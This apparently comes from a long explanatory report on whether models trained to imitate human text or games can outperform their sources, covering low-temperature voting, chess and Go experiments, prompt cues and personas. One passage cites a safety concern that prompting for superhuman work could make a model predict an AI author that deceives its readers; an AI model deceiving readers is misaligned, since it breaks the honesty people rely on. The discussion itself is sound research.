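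They give two cases in which the vote wins. In the first, a single expert usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks at random. The random picks are spread over all the answers, so the best answer remains the most likely and the model makes no mistakes at low temperature. In the second, each expert knows one area perfectly and guesses elsewhere. Suppose four experts each know a different quarter of the questions, and every question has ten possible answers. Each expert scores 32.5%, with 25% from knowledge and 7.5% from lucky guesses. The average distribution also gives the right answer a probability of 32.5%, but each wrong answer gets only 7.5%, so the most likely answer is always right.

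### When writers share a misconception

Suppose ten people write equally often about a question, and each gives one answer. Four are right, and the other six make six different errors. A model that imitates them perfectly is right 40% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1, but choosing its most likely answer is right every time. This works like a vote in which the correct answer needs more support than any other single answer, but not a majority. The vote goes wrong when a wrong answer has more support than the correct one.

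Now suppose that three of ten people are right, five share a misconception and two make other errors. A model that imitates them is right 30% of the time if it samples its answer, and never right if it always picks the most likely one. The table shows the chance of a correct answer at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Four right, six different errors | Three right, five share an error |
|---|---|---|
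| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 11% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The left column shows a failure of level and the right column a failure of ranking.

On a single question, the model in the left column ties with the four people who were right. It can outperform everyone only if different people are right on different questions. If four writers were right on each question, but the four varied so that every writer scored 40% overall, the model at low temperature would score 100%. If the same four were right every time, it would tie with them. In the right column, if the writers who were right varied in the same way, each writer would score 30% and the model would score 0%.

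In practice, errors are often shared. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on questions about Colombia's legal system. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some of that shortfall could come from giving weak models an equal vote. Language models also learn from overlapping text, so their errors may be more alike than those of people who work independently.

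In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced for that problem. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

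When the wrong solutions contained random errors, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a 59% share. Each problem had one correct and one wrong solution, so the model must have learned this preference from patterns across problems. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter. The model therefore preferred the truth to random errors, but not to a false rule that it could learn equally well. However, models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference for the truth even over random errors, and with one false rule of a different design, the correct solution's share was 55.6%.

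### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained models with 50 million parameters, called ChessFormers, to predict the text of game records one character at a time. Each model's training data included only games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers gave the models no board, rules or player ratings. To rate the models, they had each one play 100 games against each of three weakened versions of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

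At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give the first model's rating as about 1450. Both models outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not do so at any temperature tested.

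The gains came mostly from a few positions. The researchers took 100 games that the weakest-trained model played against the easiest Stockfish, and compared the model's moves at temperatures of 0.001 and 1 from the same positions. The lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to about 40%, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time at the lower temperature, compared with 22.6% at the higher one. This pattern fits the idea of voting, because a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder, and if different players blunder differently, the better move still has the highest probability.

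Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They say a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but this isn't true of a player rated 1500 compared with one rated 2000. To check this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, and found the most variety in the games of players rated up to 1000 and the least in those of players rated up to 1500.

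This evidence is suggestive at best. It compares only three datasets, and most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measurement leaves out much of the middle of the game. Many openings offer several good moves, so varied moves are not necessarily varied mistakes. And a small model that learns chess only from lists of moves may struggle to get past 1500, whatever data it is trained on.

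Rare positions also complicate the idea of a vote. If only one person has ever played from a position, there are no other votes to count, so the model has to treat similar positions alike. Zhang and colleagues found some sign of this in the model's internal activity, which grouped positions by which side was winning.

Later work suggests that the benefit of a lower temperature does not depend on human data. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) studied a chess model that imitates a search program, and found that sharpening its move probabilities raised its playing strength by 361 Elo points. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. But they say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not. In their chess model, the better move already had substantial probability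 because people had played moves like it.

### Selection and generalization

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of errors "skill denoising" and add two other ways a model can outperform its sources. One is "skill selection", in which the experts write more about what they know. The other is "skill generalization", in which the model combines what different experts know to answer questions that none of them could.

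Through selection, a model can outperform the experts it imitates even at a temperature of 1, if they write more often about what they know best. Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of the questions in their own field correctly and 30% of those in the other's. On a test divided equally between the fields, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about both fields, a perfect imitator also scores 60%. But if the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer 80% of the text about cryptography, the imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, which is higher than either expert's score. At this temperature, the imitator averages over what the two would write on each question, so the ceiling argument still limits it to the better expert's accuracy on that question, and its overall score can't exceed 90%.

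For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampled in this way can outperform both only if

average of [r_a(x) − r_b(x)] × [g(a | x) − g(b | x)] > 0

Here r_a(x) is expert a's expected reward on question x, and g(a | x) is the share of the text about x that a wrote. The condition requires that experts who are better on a question tend to write more about it. This is necessary but not sufficient. A lawyer who knew more and wrote more than the other experts about everything would satisfy it, but the mixture would still be worse than the lawyer alone.

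Selection can also make the correct answer more common than a misconception, even when more writers hold the misconception. Suppose that three of ten writers know the answer and five share an error, but the three write twice as much about the subject as each of the others. Six of every 13 answers would then be right and five would contain the misconception, so the most likely answer would be correct. The prompt can help in a similar way if it leads the model to infer a more skilled author.

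Abreu and colleagues tested all three mechanisms with simulated experts. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that no model could have already learned the facts. Each expert knew some facts, had false beliefs about others, and wrote paragraphs of simple sentences such as "The capital of A is B". The researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs and asked it to complete the facts.

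In the denoising case, the experts' errors were random and independent. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, the model's most likely answers were more than 80% accurate. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts', as the averaging theorem predicts.

In the selection experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas, and wrote mostly about those areas. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. The false facts in this experiment also appear to have been random substitutions, so voting may have contributed to the result. A stricter test would give the non-experts the same misconception.

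Generalization was harder. One expert might know who wrote a song and another where that songwriter was born, so neither could say where the song's writer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on the single facts and 80,000 examples of two-step questions that one expert could answer. It then correctly answered 34% of the questions that required facts from two experts. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, scored 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the result to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. They point out that writing out the step turns generalization back into selection, because some expert knows each fact.

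These questions resemble the prompts Sutskever had in mind, since nobody in the training data could answer them. The model went beyond every expert, but only by linking two known facts. It failed on most questions even though it had learned nearly all the individual facts. Extrapolating to a person of unprecedented insight would take much more. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover skill discovery, in which a model would presumably gain an ability that none of its sources had.

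### Why a model may not even match its sources

The theory so far assumes that the model imitates its sources perfectly. Real models make errors of their own, and in a long response these can add up. If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, its chance of a flawless result falls below 50% after 69 steps.

Actual models can do worse than this calculation suggests. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total as new words came in. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes within 15 steps. The researchers then inserted mistakes into the record of a model's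 earlier answers, and found that the more they inserted, the more mistakes the model made later. Larger models had the same problem, while models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation. In human writing, a page full of errors probably continues with more errors, so a good predictor should assign them a higher probability. The model can do the addition, but its own earlier mistakes make a wrong total a more plausible continuation.

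Another problem can arise during training. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how close a model trained on next-token prediction comes to its source. If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the source exactly, then with enough data the model's average quality approaches the source's, however long the texts are. Otherwise, training may select a much worse setting than the best one available, and the gap can grow in proportion to the length of the texts. Rohatgi and colleagues call this error amplification, and it persists even with unlimited data.

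This happens because log loss gives a great deal of weight to rare texts that the model predicts badly. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, which is easiest to follow with texts of 10,000 tokens, each either 0 or 1. One text in 10,000 consists entirely of 1s, and in the rest the tokens are fair coin flips. The model distinguishes the two kinds of text, but a single parameter θ, between 0 and 1, controls its predictions for both. At θ = 0, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to a 1 in either kind, which is exactly right for the ordinary texts. At θ = 1, that probability is 0.73 in the rare text and 0.5025 in the ordinary ones.

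Moving θ from 0 to 1 reduces the loss on the rare text by about 3,800 nats, or 0.38 nats when averaged over all texts, and increases the loss on an ordinary text by only 0.125 nats. Training therefore leads to θ = 1, which lowers the pretraining loss but makes typical text worse, because the model now flips a slightly biased coin in nearly everything it writes. The bias doesn't help it produce the rare text, since even at a probability of 0.73 per token it will almost never write 10,000 1s in a row. Measured by squared Hellinger distance, which both studies use to compare distributions, the model is about 300 times further from the source than it would have been at θ = 0.

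Better training methods can reduce the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that one known statistical method keeps the error within a constant factor of the best possible, but it requires a search that is impractical for large models. For a simple class of models that predict binary tokens, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient method whose worst-case factor grows only with the square root of the length. In the example, that factor would be roughly 100 instead of 10,000. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient method that stays within the same class of models can do better in general.

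These are worst-case results, and neither study measures the amplification factor for a large language model trained on human text. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case to show that every token-by-token objective can fail, but the best available error in that case is so small that it would hardly matter even after amplification. A larger model may also reproduce its sources more closely, which leaves less error to amplify.

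## Can a text predictor be asked for better work than its usual authors produce?

A prompt can improve a base model's answers by making the text look like a skilled person's work. This works only up to the level of skill found in the training text. If a prompt asks for work better than any person has produced, the most likely continuation may be fiction or a hoax rather than work of that quality.

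### How a predictor infers who is writing

A base model's training text comes from many kinds of author, and the prompt is evidence about which kind is writing. If a stands for a type of author, the probability of a response is a weighted sum over all the types:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) × p(y | x, a)

By Bayes' rule, the weight p(a | x) is proportional to p(a) × p(x | a), where p(a) is how common author type a is and p(x | a) is how likely such an author would be to write the prompt x. What comes next in a text depends on who is writing it, so a good predictor has to behave roughly as if it calculated these weights, though it need not do so explicitly.

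Suppose experts are 5% of the people who write about a subject and are right 90% of the time, while everyone else is right 40% of the time. With no clue to the author, the model's expected accuracy is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 40%, or 42.5%. If the prompt includes a cue that experts write ten times as often as other people, such as a technical term used correctly, the odds that the author is an expert rise from 5:95 to 50:95, a probability of about 34%. Expected accuracy then rises to about 57%. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise it to 82%. More cues would bring it closer to 90% but never above, because at best the model imitates an expert.

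These figures are for a temperature of 1. At a low temperature a cue can have a larger effect, because it can change which answer is most likely. If the question has only two possible answers, the wrong one starts with a probability of 57.5%, and a model at a temperature near 0 always gives it. The first cue raises the probability of the right answer to 57%, and the model then always gives that answer instead.

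How much a cue helps depends on how much more often experts write it than other people do, rather than on its literal meaning. Anyone can write "I am an expert", and if experts write it only 1.25 times as often as others, it raises accuracy from 42.5% to 43.1%.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a prompt can show a model that certain words appeared in a document, but not that the words are true. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model claimed to have a full solution and described it in generalities. They note that a document claiming to solve the problem might not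 be the model's best attempt at solving it.

### A chess model that estimates skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a text predictor internally estimates the author's skill. Like the ChessFormers, Karvonen's two small models learned to predict game records from Lichess, using 16 million games. A probe on the larger model's internal activity distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. The model's training therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the first probe's improvement over random guessing.

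To test whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference between the averages is a "skill vector", which Karvonen added to or subtracted from the model's activity during play. The table gives win rates over 5,000 games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, with a draw counted as half a win.

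| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Games that open with 20 random moves look as if very weak players played them, and the probe classified 99.4% of them that way. The larger model's win rate in these games was 53 percentage points lower than from a normal start, and adding the vector recovered half of that drop. At least part of the drop therefore came from the model imitating weak players rather than being unable to handle strange positions. The gains are the best that Karvonen found after trying several strengths of the vector, so they may be somewhat overstated.

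### When the prompt contains mistakes

A prompt can suggest a careless author as well as a skilled one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reported that Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, tended to write worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs. Telling it to write correct code did not remove the gap, and the gap was wider in larger models. We would expect both results if the model infers the author from the prompt, since careless programmers are also told to write correct code, and a better predictor should pick up more signs of carelessness.

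*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found a much larger drop when it gave four models the first part of a program to finish. When that part was sound, the models solved 41.1% to 54.9% of one set of problems at the first attempt. When it contained a potential bug, they solved 0.5% to 3.1%, fewer than with no starting code. This drop is harder to interpret because the models had to work around the bug, so even a careful continuation could fail. The paper suggests that the models either missed small changes in the code or could not work around them.

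Models also make well-known mistakes when nothing in the prompt is wrong. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models code from real Java projects, leading up to a line that the original programmers had got wrong and later fixed. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original programmers' bugs. The models may have memorised the old code, or the mistake may be one that many programmers would make at that point. Either way, this is a failure of ranking, because the wrong line is more likely than the correct one.

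Much newer models still follow bad examples. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that can explore and edit a whole project. The agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether some similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when that code was insecure. In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web application. Having insecure applications already in the project reduced the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4% on average, compared with having no other applications there.

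This looks more like copying than author inference. Security flaws already in the project made little difference when they were of a kind that could not occur in the new application, whereas any flaw should have made the agents' code worse if they had been imitating a careless programmer. When the researchers asked agents to explain an insecure choice, 76.5% of the explanations cited following similar code elsewhere, although a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be inaccurate. Agents that reviewed their insecure code found the flaw 69.9% of the time, so they often had the knowledge to avoid it. Security warnings reduced the copying but did not stop it.

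Not every test finds such an effect. *SoK* (2025) gave models either the vulnerable or the repaired versions of 200 functions from real software, and the models that saw repaired code reproduced vulnerabilities just as often as those that saw vulnerable code. Sun and colleagues ran known exploits against the finished code, so their measure at least does not depend on how similar two pieces of code look.

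### Questions that people often get wrong

A good predictor also learns people's misconceptions. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

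The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

Two features of the test exaggerate this trend. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, which favours small models that give uninformative answers, and they discarded some questions because the largest GPT-3 had answered them correctly. But a family of models that was not used to choose the questions showed the same trend. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better. So the larger models had learned both more facts and more misconceptions. On the original questions, better predictors of human text were more likely to rank the false answer first.

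The prompt behind the 58% figure encouraged the model to be truthful, but it helped less than that figure suggests. It produced more truthful answers than other prompts did, mostly by replacing false answers with non-committal ones. The share of answers that were both true and informative stayed about the same, at only 21%, compared with 87% for the person.

Lin and colleagues added results for several newer systems, including two that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. These did better than the plain predictors but still scored well below the person. According to *DISCO* (2025), the researchers have since removed outdated questions from the test and now recommend a simpler format in which a model chooses between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one.

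### Telling a model that it is an expert

Users often try to get better answers by opening a prompt with a persona, such as "You are an expert in mathematics". *Principled Personas* (2025) sets the modest standard that a relevant expert persona should do no worse than no persona.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports experiments in which personas often failed to improve a language model's answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks, which a language model scored out of 10, expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for programming. One model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice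 as 35/36. With a mathematician's persona, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

Expert personas seem to change the style of an answer more than the knowledge in it. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Answers given with a role showed deeper expertise but were less clear, and roles worked best for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology. Hu and colleagues likewise found that their science persona added structure rather than facts, and that the structure suited the model doing the scoring. In models trained on written-out reasoning, almost any persona improved scores for reasoning, programming and science, whether or not it matched the subject. The longer prompt alone may have produced that gain. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*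 (2026) describes earlier results as similarly mixed, with effects on accuracy that are often small and hard to predict.

Author inference can explain why the gains are small. Post-trained models already answer much as a knowledgeable person would. If training has raised the weight on experts in the earlier example from 5% to 95%, accuracy starts at 87.5%, and a cue ten times as common among experts adds only about two points, compared with 15 for the base model. Author inference does not explain why accuracy would fall. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they did not test this directly.

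### Labelling good text during pretraining

Developers can label training text by quality and then ask the model for text with the good label, rather than rely on a phrase in the prompt to imply quality. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored text with a reward model and trained language models to predict text given its score. Asking for the good score cut the rate of undesirable output, such as offensive text or poor code, by up to a factor of ten. The models still performed about as well on other tasks as conventionally trained models. This was the best overall of the five methods they tried, although *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that filtering out bad text gave better results on a programming test.

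A label can also do something that a cue about the author cannot. Suppose that a checker labels 90% of right answers "good", along with 10% of wrong ones. In the earlier example, where 42.5% of all answers are right, 87% of those with the label are right. Among the experts' answers, 99% of those with the label are right, which is above the experts' own 90%. The label selects the best of what each author wrote, whereas a cue only selects the author. In symbols,

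p(y | x, good) ∝ p(y | x) × p(good | x, y)

The distribution of answers given a quality label has the same form as the solution for post-training, with the probability of the label in place of the reward term. For this to help with a new question, the model must have learned which answers would earn the label. If it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, asking for a good answer won't make a right one more likely.

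Korbak, Shi and colleagues mainly show that labels help a model avoid bad text. There is less evidence that labels help it produce excellent text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) cites earlier work in which people preferred models' answers when the prompt asked for a high quality score. It also studies labels that are easier to obtain, which identify a document's source, such as its web address.

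Training with labels can make a model perform worse when the user's prompt lacks them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with and without labels describing each text's source. Given only a short prompt, the models trained with labels were worse at working out what kind of text they were continuing. With a longer prompt, they did this as well as the models trained without labels, and they did better on later tasks. A model that usually receives the source as a label gets less practice at inferring it from a few words.

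### Requests that no human author fits

Suppose a user wants a proof that no mathematician has found, and might prompt a base model with the title of a paper that claims to contain one. Plenty of such papers exist, and nearly all are wrong. If there are 1,000 mistaken, joking or fictional documents with similar titles for every genuine proof, a good predictor assigns the genuine proof a probability of about 0.1%. The model may well be able to write better mathematics, but a flawed proof is the more plausible continuation.

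Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this problem with a textbook presented as solving AI alignment, which could easily be an April Fools' joke. They propose adding evidence to the prompt, such as detailed reviews or news reports from reliable sources. In the proof example, evidence 1,000 times as likely to accompany a genuine proof as one that isn't genuine would raise the genuine proof's weight to one half.

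Another idea is to date the text decades ahead, when people will presumably know more. A model trained on text from the past may treat such a date as a sign of fiction. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, and it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its answers were erratic: it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same one dated 2100, and it did not treat snow in New York in July as a sign that an article was fake. Hubinger and colleagues also dropped an example in which a future date had seemed to improve a model's answer, because further tests made them doubt the effect.

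Strong evidence of quality can also suggest that the author is not human. Hubinger and colleagues observe that an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by top human players in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. They therefore expect careful prompting to produce, at best, work that some conceivable person or group of people could do. Beyond that, the model would be predicting the output of an AI system. This worries them mainly for safety reasons, because that system might deceive its readers.

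Predicting text by an AI author does not necessarily lower the quality, since chess programs play better than people. But inferring a stronger author does not give the model that author's abilities. A model that cannot find a proof will not find it by predicting what a superhuman mathematician would write. Hubinger and colleagues recommend making requests gradually more ambitious and stopping when the results no longer improve.

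### Does skill extend beyond the data?

The mixture formula assumes a fixed list of authors, so no request can select someone better than the best author on it. But a model may represent skill as a scale rather than a list, and could then write with more skill than any author in its training data. Sutskever suggested something similar when he spoke of a person with greater insight than anyone alive.

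Karvonen's chess model offers some support. Shifting its internal activity along a single direction could raise or lower its playing strength. The direction came from ordinary games, yet it also helped in positions that skilled players would hardly ever reach. The model evidently learned something about skill that carried over to unfamiliar situations.

That is different from skill beyond the data, though. In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the larger model's win rate by less than three percentage points, and adding it too strongly produced illegal moves and random characters. Karvonen also notes that the average player in the training games, rated about 1690, was stronger than the model, so even a large improvement might have stayed within the range of the data.

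A skill scale learned from examples may also measure traits that tend to accompany skill. Strong and weak chess players choose different openings, for instance, and the skill vector would include that difference. The persona results suggest something similar in language, since expert roles added depth and structure without reliably improving accuracy. Moving further along such a scale could produce text that only looks more expert.

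Asking for a higher score than any in the training text has the same weakness. If the scores run from 1 to 10, the model has never been trained on a 12. It might treat a 12 as a 10, ignore it or extend whatever trend it has learned. Near the top, that trend may reflect the grader's mistakes. Suppose that one text in 1,000 is outstanding, and that the grader gives a 10 to 90% of outstanding texts and to 1% of the rest. Only about 8% of the texts with a 10 are then outstanding, so a model that extends the trend may mostly produce text that appeals to the grader rather than outstanding text.

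Researchers could test this directly with chess by training a model on games by players rated up to 1500, with the ratings written at the start of each game, and then asking it to play as someone rated 2000. They would need to compare its moves with those it makes when asked to play at 1500, using the same temperature for both, because a lower temperature can improve play without any extrapolation.

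## Do the strongest chess and Go programs choose the moves people would choose?

Strong programs choose the move a person played in about half of the positions in professional Go games, and in roughly 37% to 48% of positions in online chess games. Programs trained to imitate people match more of those moves but play worse. But some programs match people more often as they get stronger, and most match strong players better than weak ones.

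### Two measurements for every move

Plausibility and quality are easier to separate in games than in text. Records of millions of games show which moves people play, and the result of the game shows whether the moves were good. Chess programs, known as engines, can also estimate the value of a single move. Stockfish expresses an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which Lichess converts into a chance of winning:

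win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn gives a 59% chance.

Suppose half of the players in a given position choose move A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, and these moves give winning chances of 52%, 60% and 30%. On average, the players have a 50% chance of winning. A model that always picks the most common move has a 52% chance, which is better than the players' average but worse than the 60% it would have if it picked B.

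Researchers usually measure plausibility by move matching, the share of positions in which a program's first choice is the move the person made. If people choose the most common move in a position only half the time, even a perfect predictor would match only 50% of their moves there, so scores far below 100% are normal.

A move's value is harder to judge than a game's result, because an engine's evaluation depends on strong play afterwards. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, found that most players below expert level struggle with lines that offer many viable alternatives. They struggle most when neither side is ahead by a full pawn, as in about two-thirds of positions. An engine's best move may therefore be a poor choice for a person who cannot find the follow-up.

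### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's network to predict expert players' Go moves. It then trained the network on games against itself, with the aim of winning "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy" (Silver, 2016). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, a method DeepMind (2017) described as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

AlphaGo Zero's network starts with random settings. It assigns a probability to every move in a position and estimates who will win. A search then explores continuations, using 1,600 simulations per move, and usually finds a stronger move than the one the network rated most probable. After many games, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search selected, and its estimates towards the actual winners. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

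In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared a network trained by self-play with one of the same architecture trained to predict human players' moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. They tested both on professional games.

| Network | Training | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
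| Self-taught, 20 blocks | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting moves, even though it was trained on amateurs' games and tested on professionals'. But the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. According to these figures, the self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, though a sentence in the paper's main text states the opposite.

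The paper plots the human-trained player's rating but does not state it. It gives ratings for the main versions of AlphaGo, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days. AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol, was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, was rated 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Starting from human games may not explain the loss, because Master also used features its developers designed by hand.

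These ratings are for the network combined with search, while the matching percentages are for the network alone. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

Of the self-taught networks, the larger one, which had more training, matched professionals' moves more often. Self-play therefore produced many human moves without any human examples. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose previously unknown variations more often.

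In another experiment in the paper, Silver and colleagues compared a network that predicted both moves and winners with a pair of separate networks, one for each task, all trained on the same self-play games. Combining the tasks slightly reduced accuracy at predicting professionals' moves but raised playing strength by about 600 points.

### Predicting chess players at each level

Chess has a wider range of human data, since Lichess records games by everyone from beginners to world champions. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) adapted the design of AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, to predict human moves. They trained nine models, called Maia, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games between players in the same 100-point range. When testing the models, they left out the opening moves, which many players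 memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

Each Maia model was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had learned from. The model for 1100-rated players predicted at most 50.8% of moves, and the model for 1900-rated players at most 52.9%. The worst result, 46% when the 1900 model predicted 1100-rated players, equalled the best result of any engine tested at any rating.

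Later models improved on this. The following scores are for the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a small language model trained on 91 million game records, each starting with the players' ratings. GPT-3.5 had no special training in chess, yet it predicted people's moves better than Maia. The comparison is uneven because GPT-3.5 is far larger, may have seen more games and received the full record of each game. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3 and reports that its lead over earlier models grew with the players' ratings.

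Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted people's moves substantially more accurately when it was given the previous seven positions as well as the current one. The earlier positions help because people follow plans and reveal their weaknesses. They don't affect which move is best, except through a few rules such as those on repetition.

### Do stronger engines play less like people?

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this by limiting how far ahead Stockfish searched. The weakest version, at depth 1, matched 39.1% of the moves of 1900-rated players. The figure fell to 35.4% at depth 5, then rose to 41.1% at depth 15. The versions at depths 11, 13 and 15 matched almost the same share of moves, even though they differed considerably in strength.

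Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, showed a clearer rise in how often it matched human moves. An early version that had barely learned to play matched 26.3% at best, and the strongest version reached 46.0%. The early versions matched weak players best, and the strongest matched 1900-rated players best. Weakening Stockfish did not make it better at predicting weak players' moves. The strongest Stockfish version tested was the best predictor for players at almost every level.

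Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, repeated the comparison with players grouped by rating.

| Predictor | Players up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela 1500 | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Leela 3200 | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

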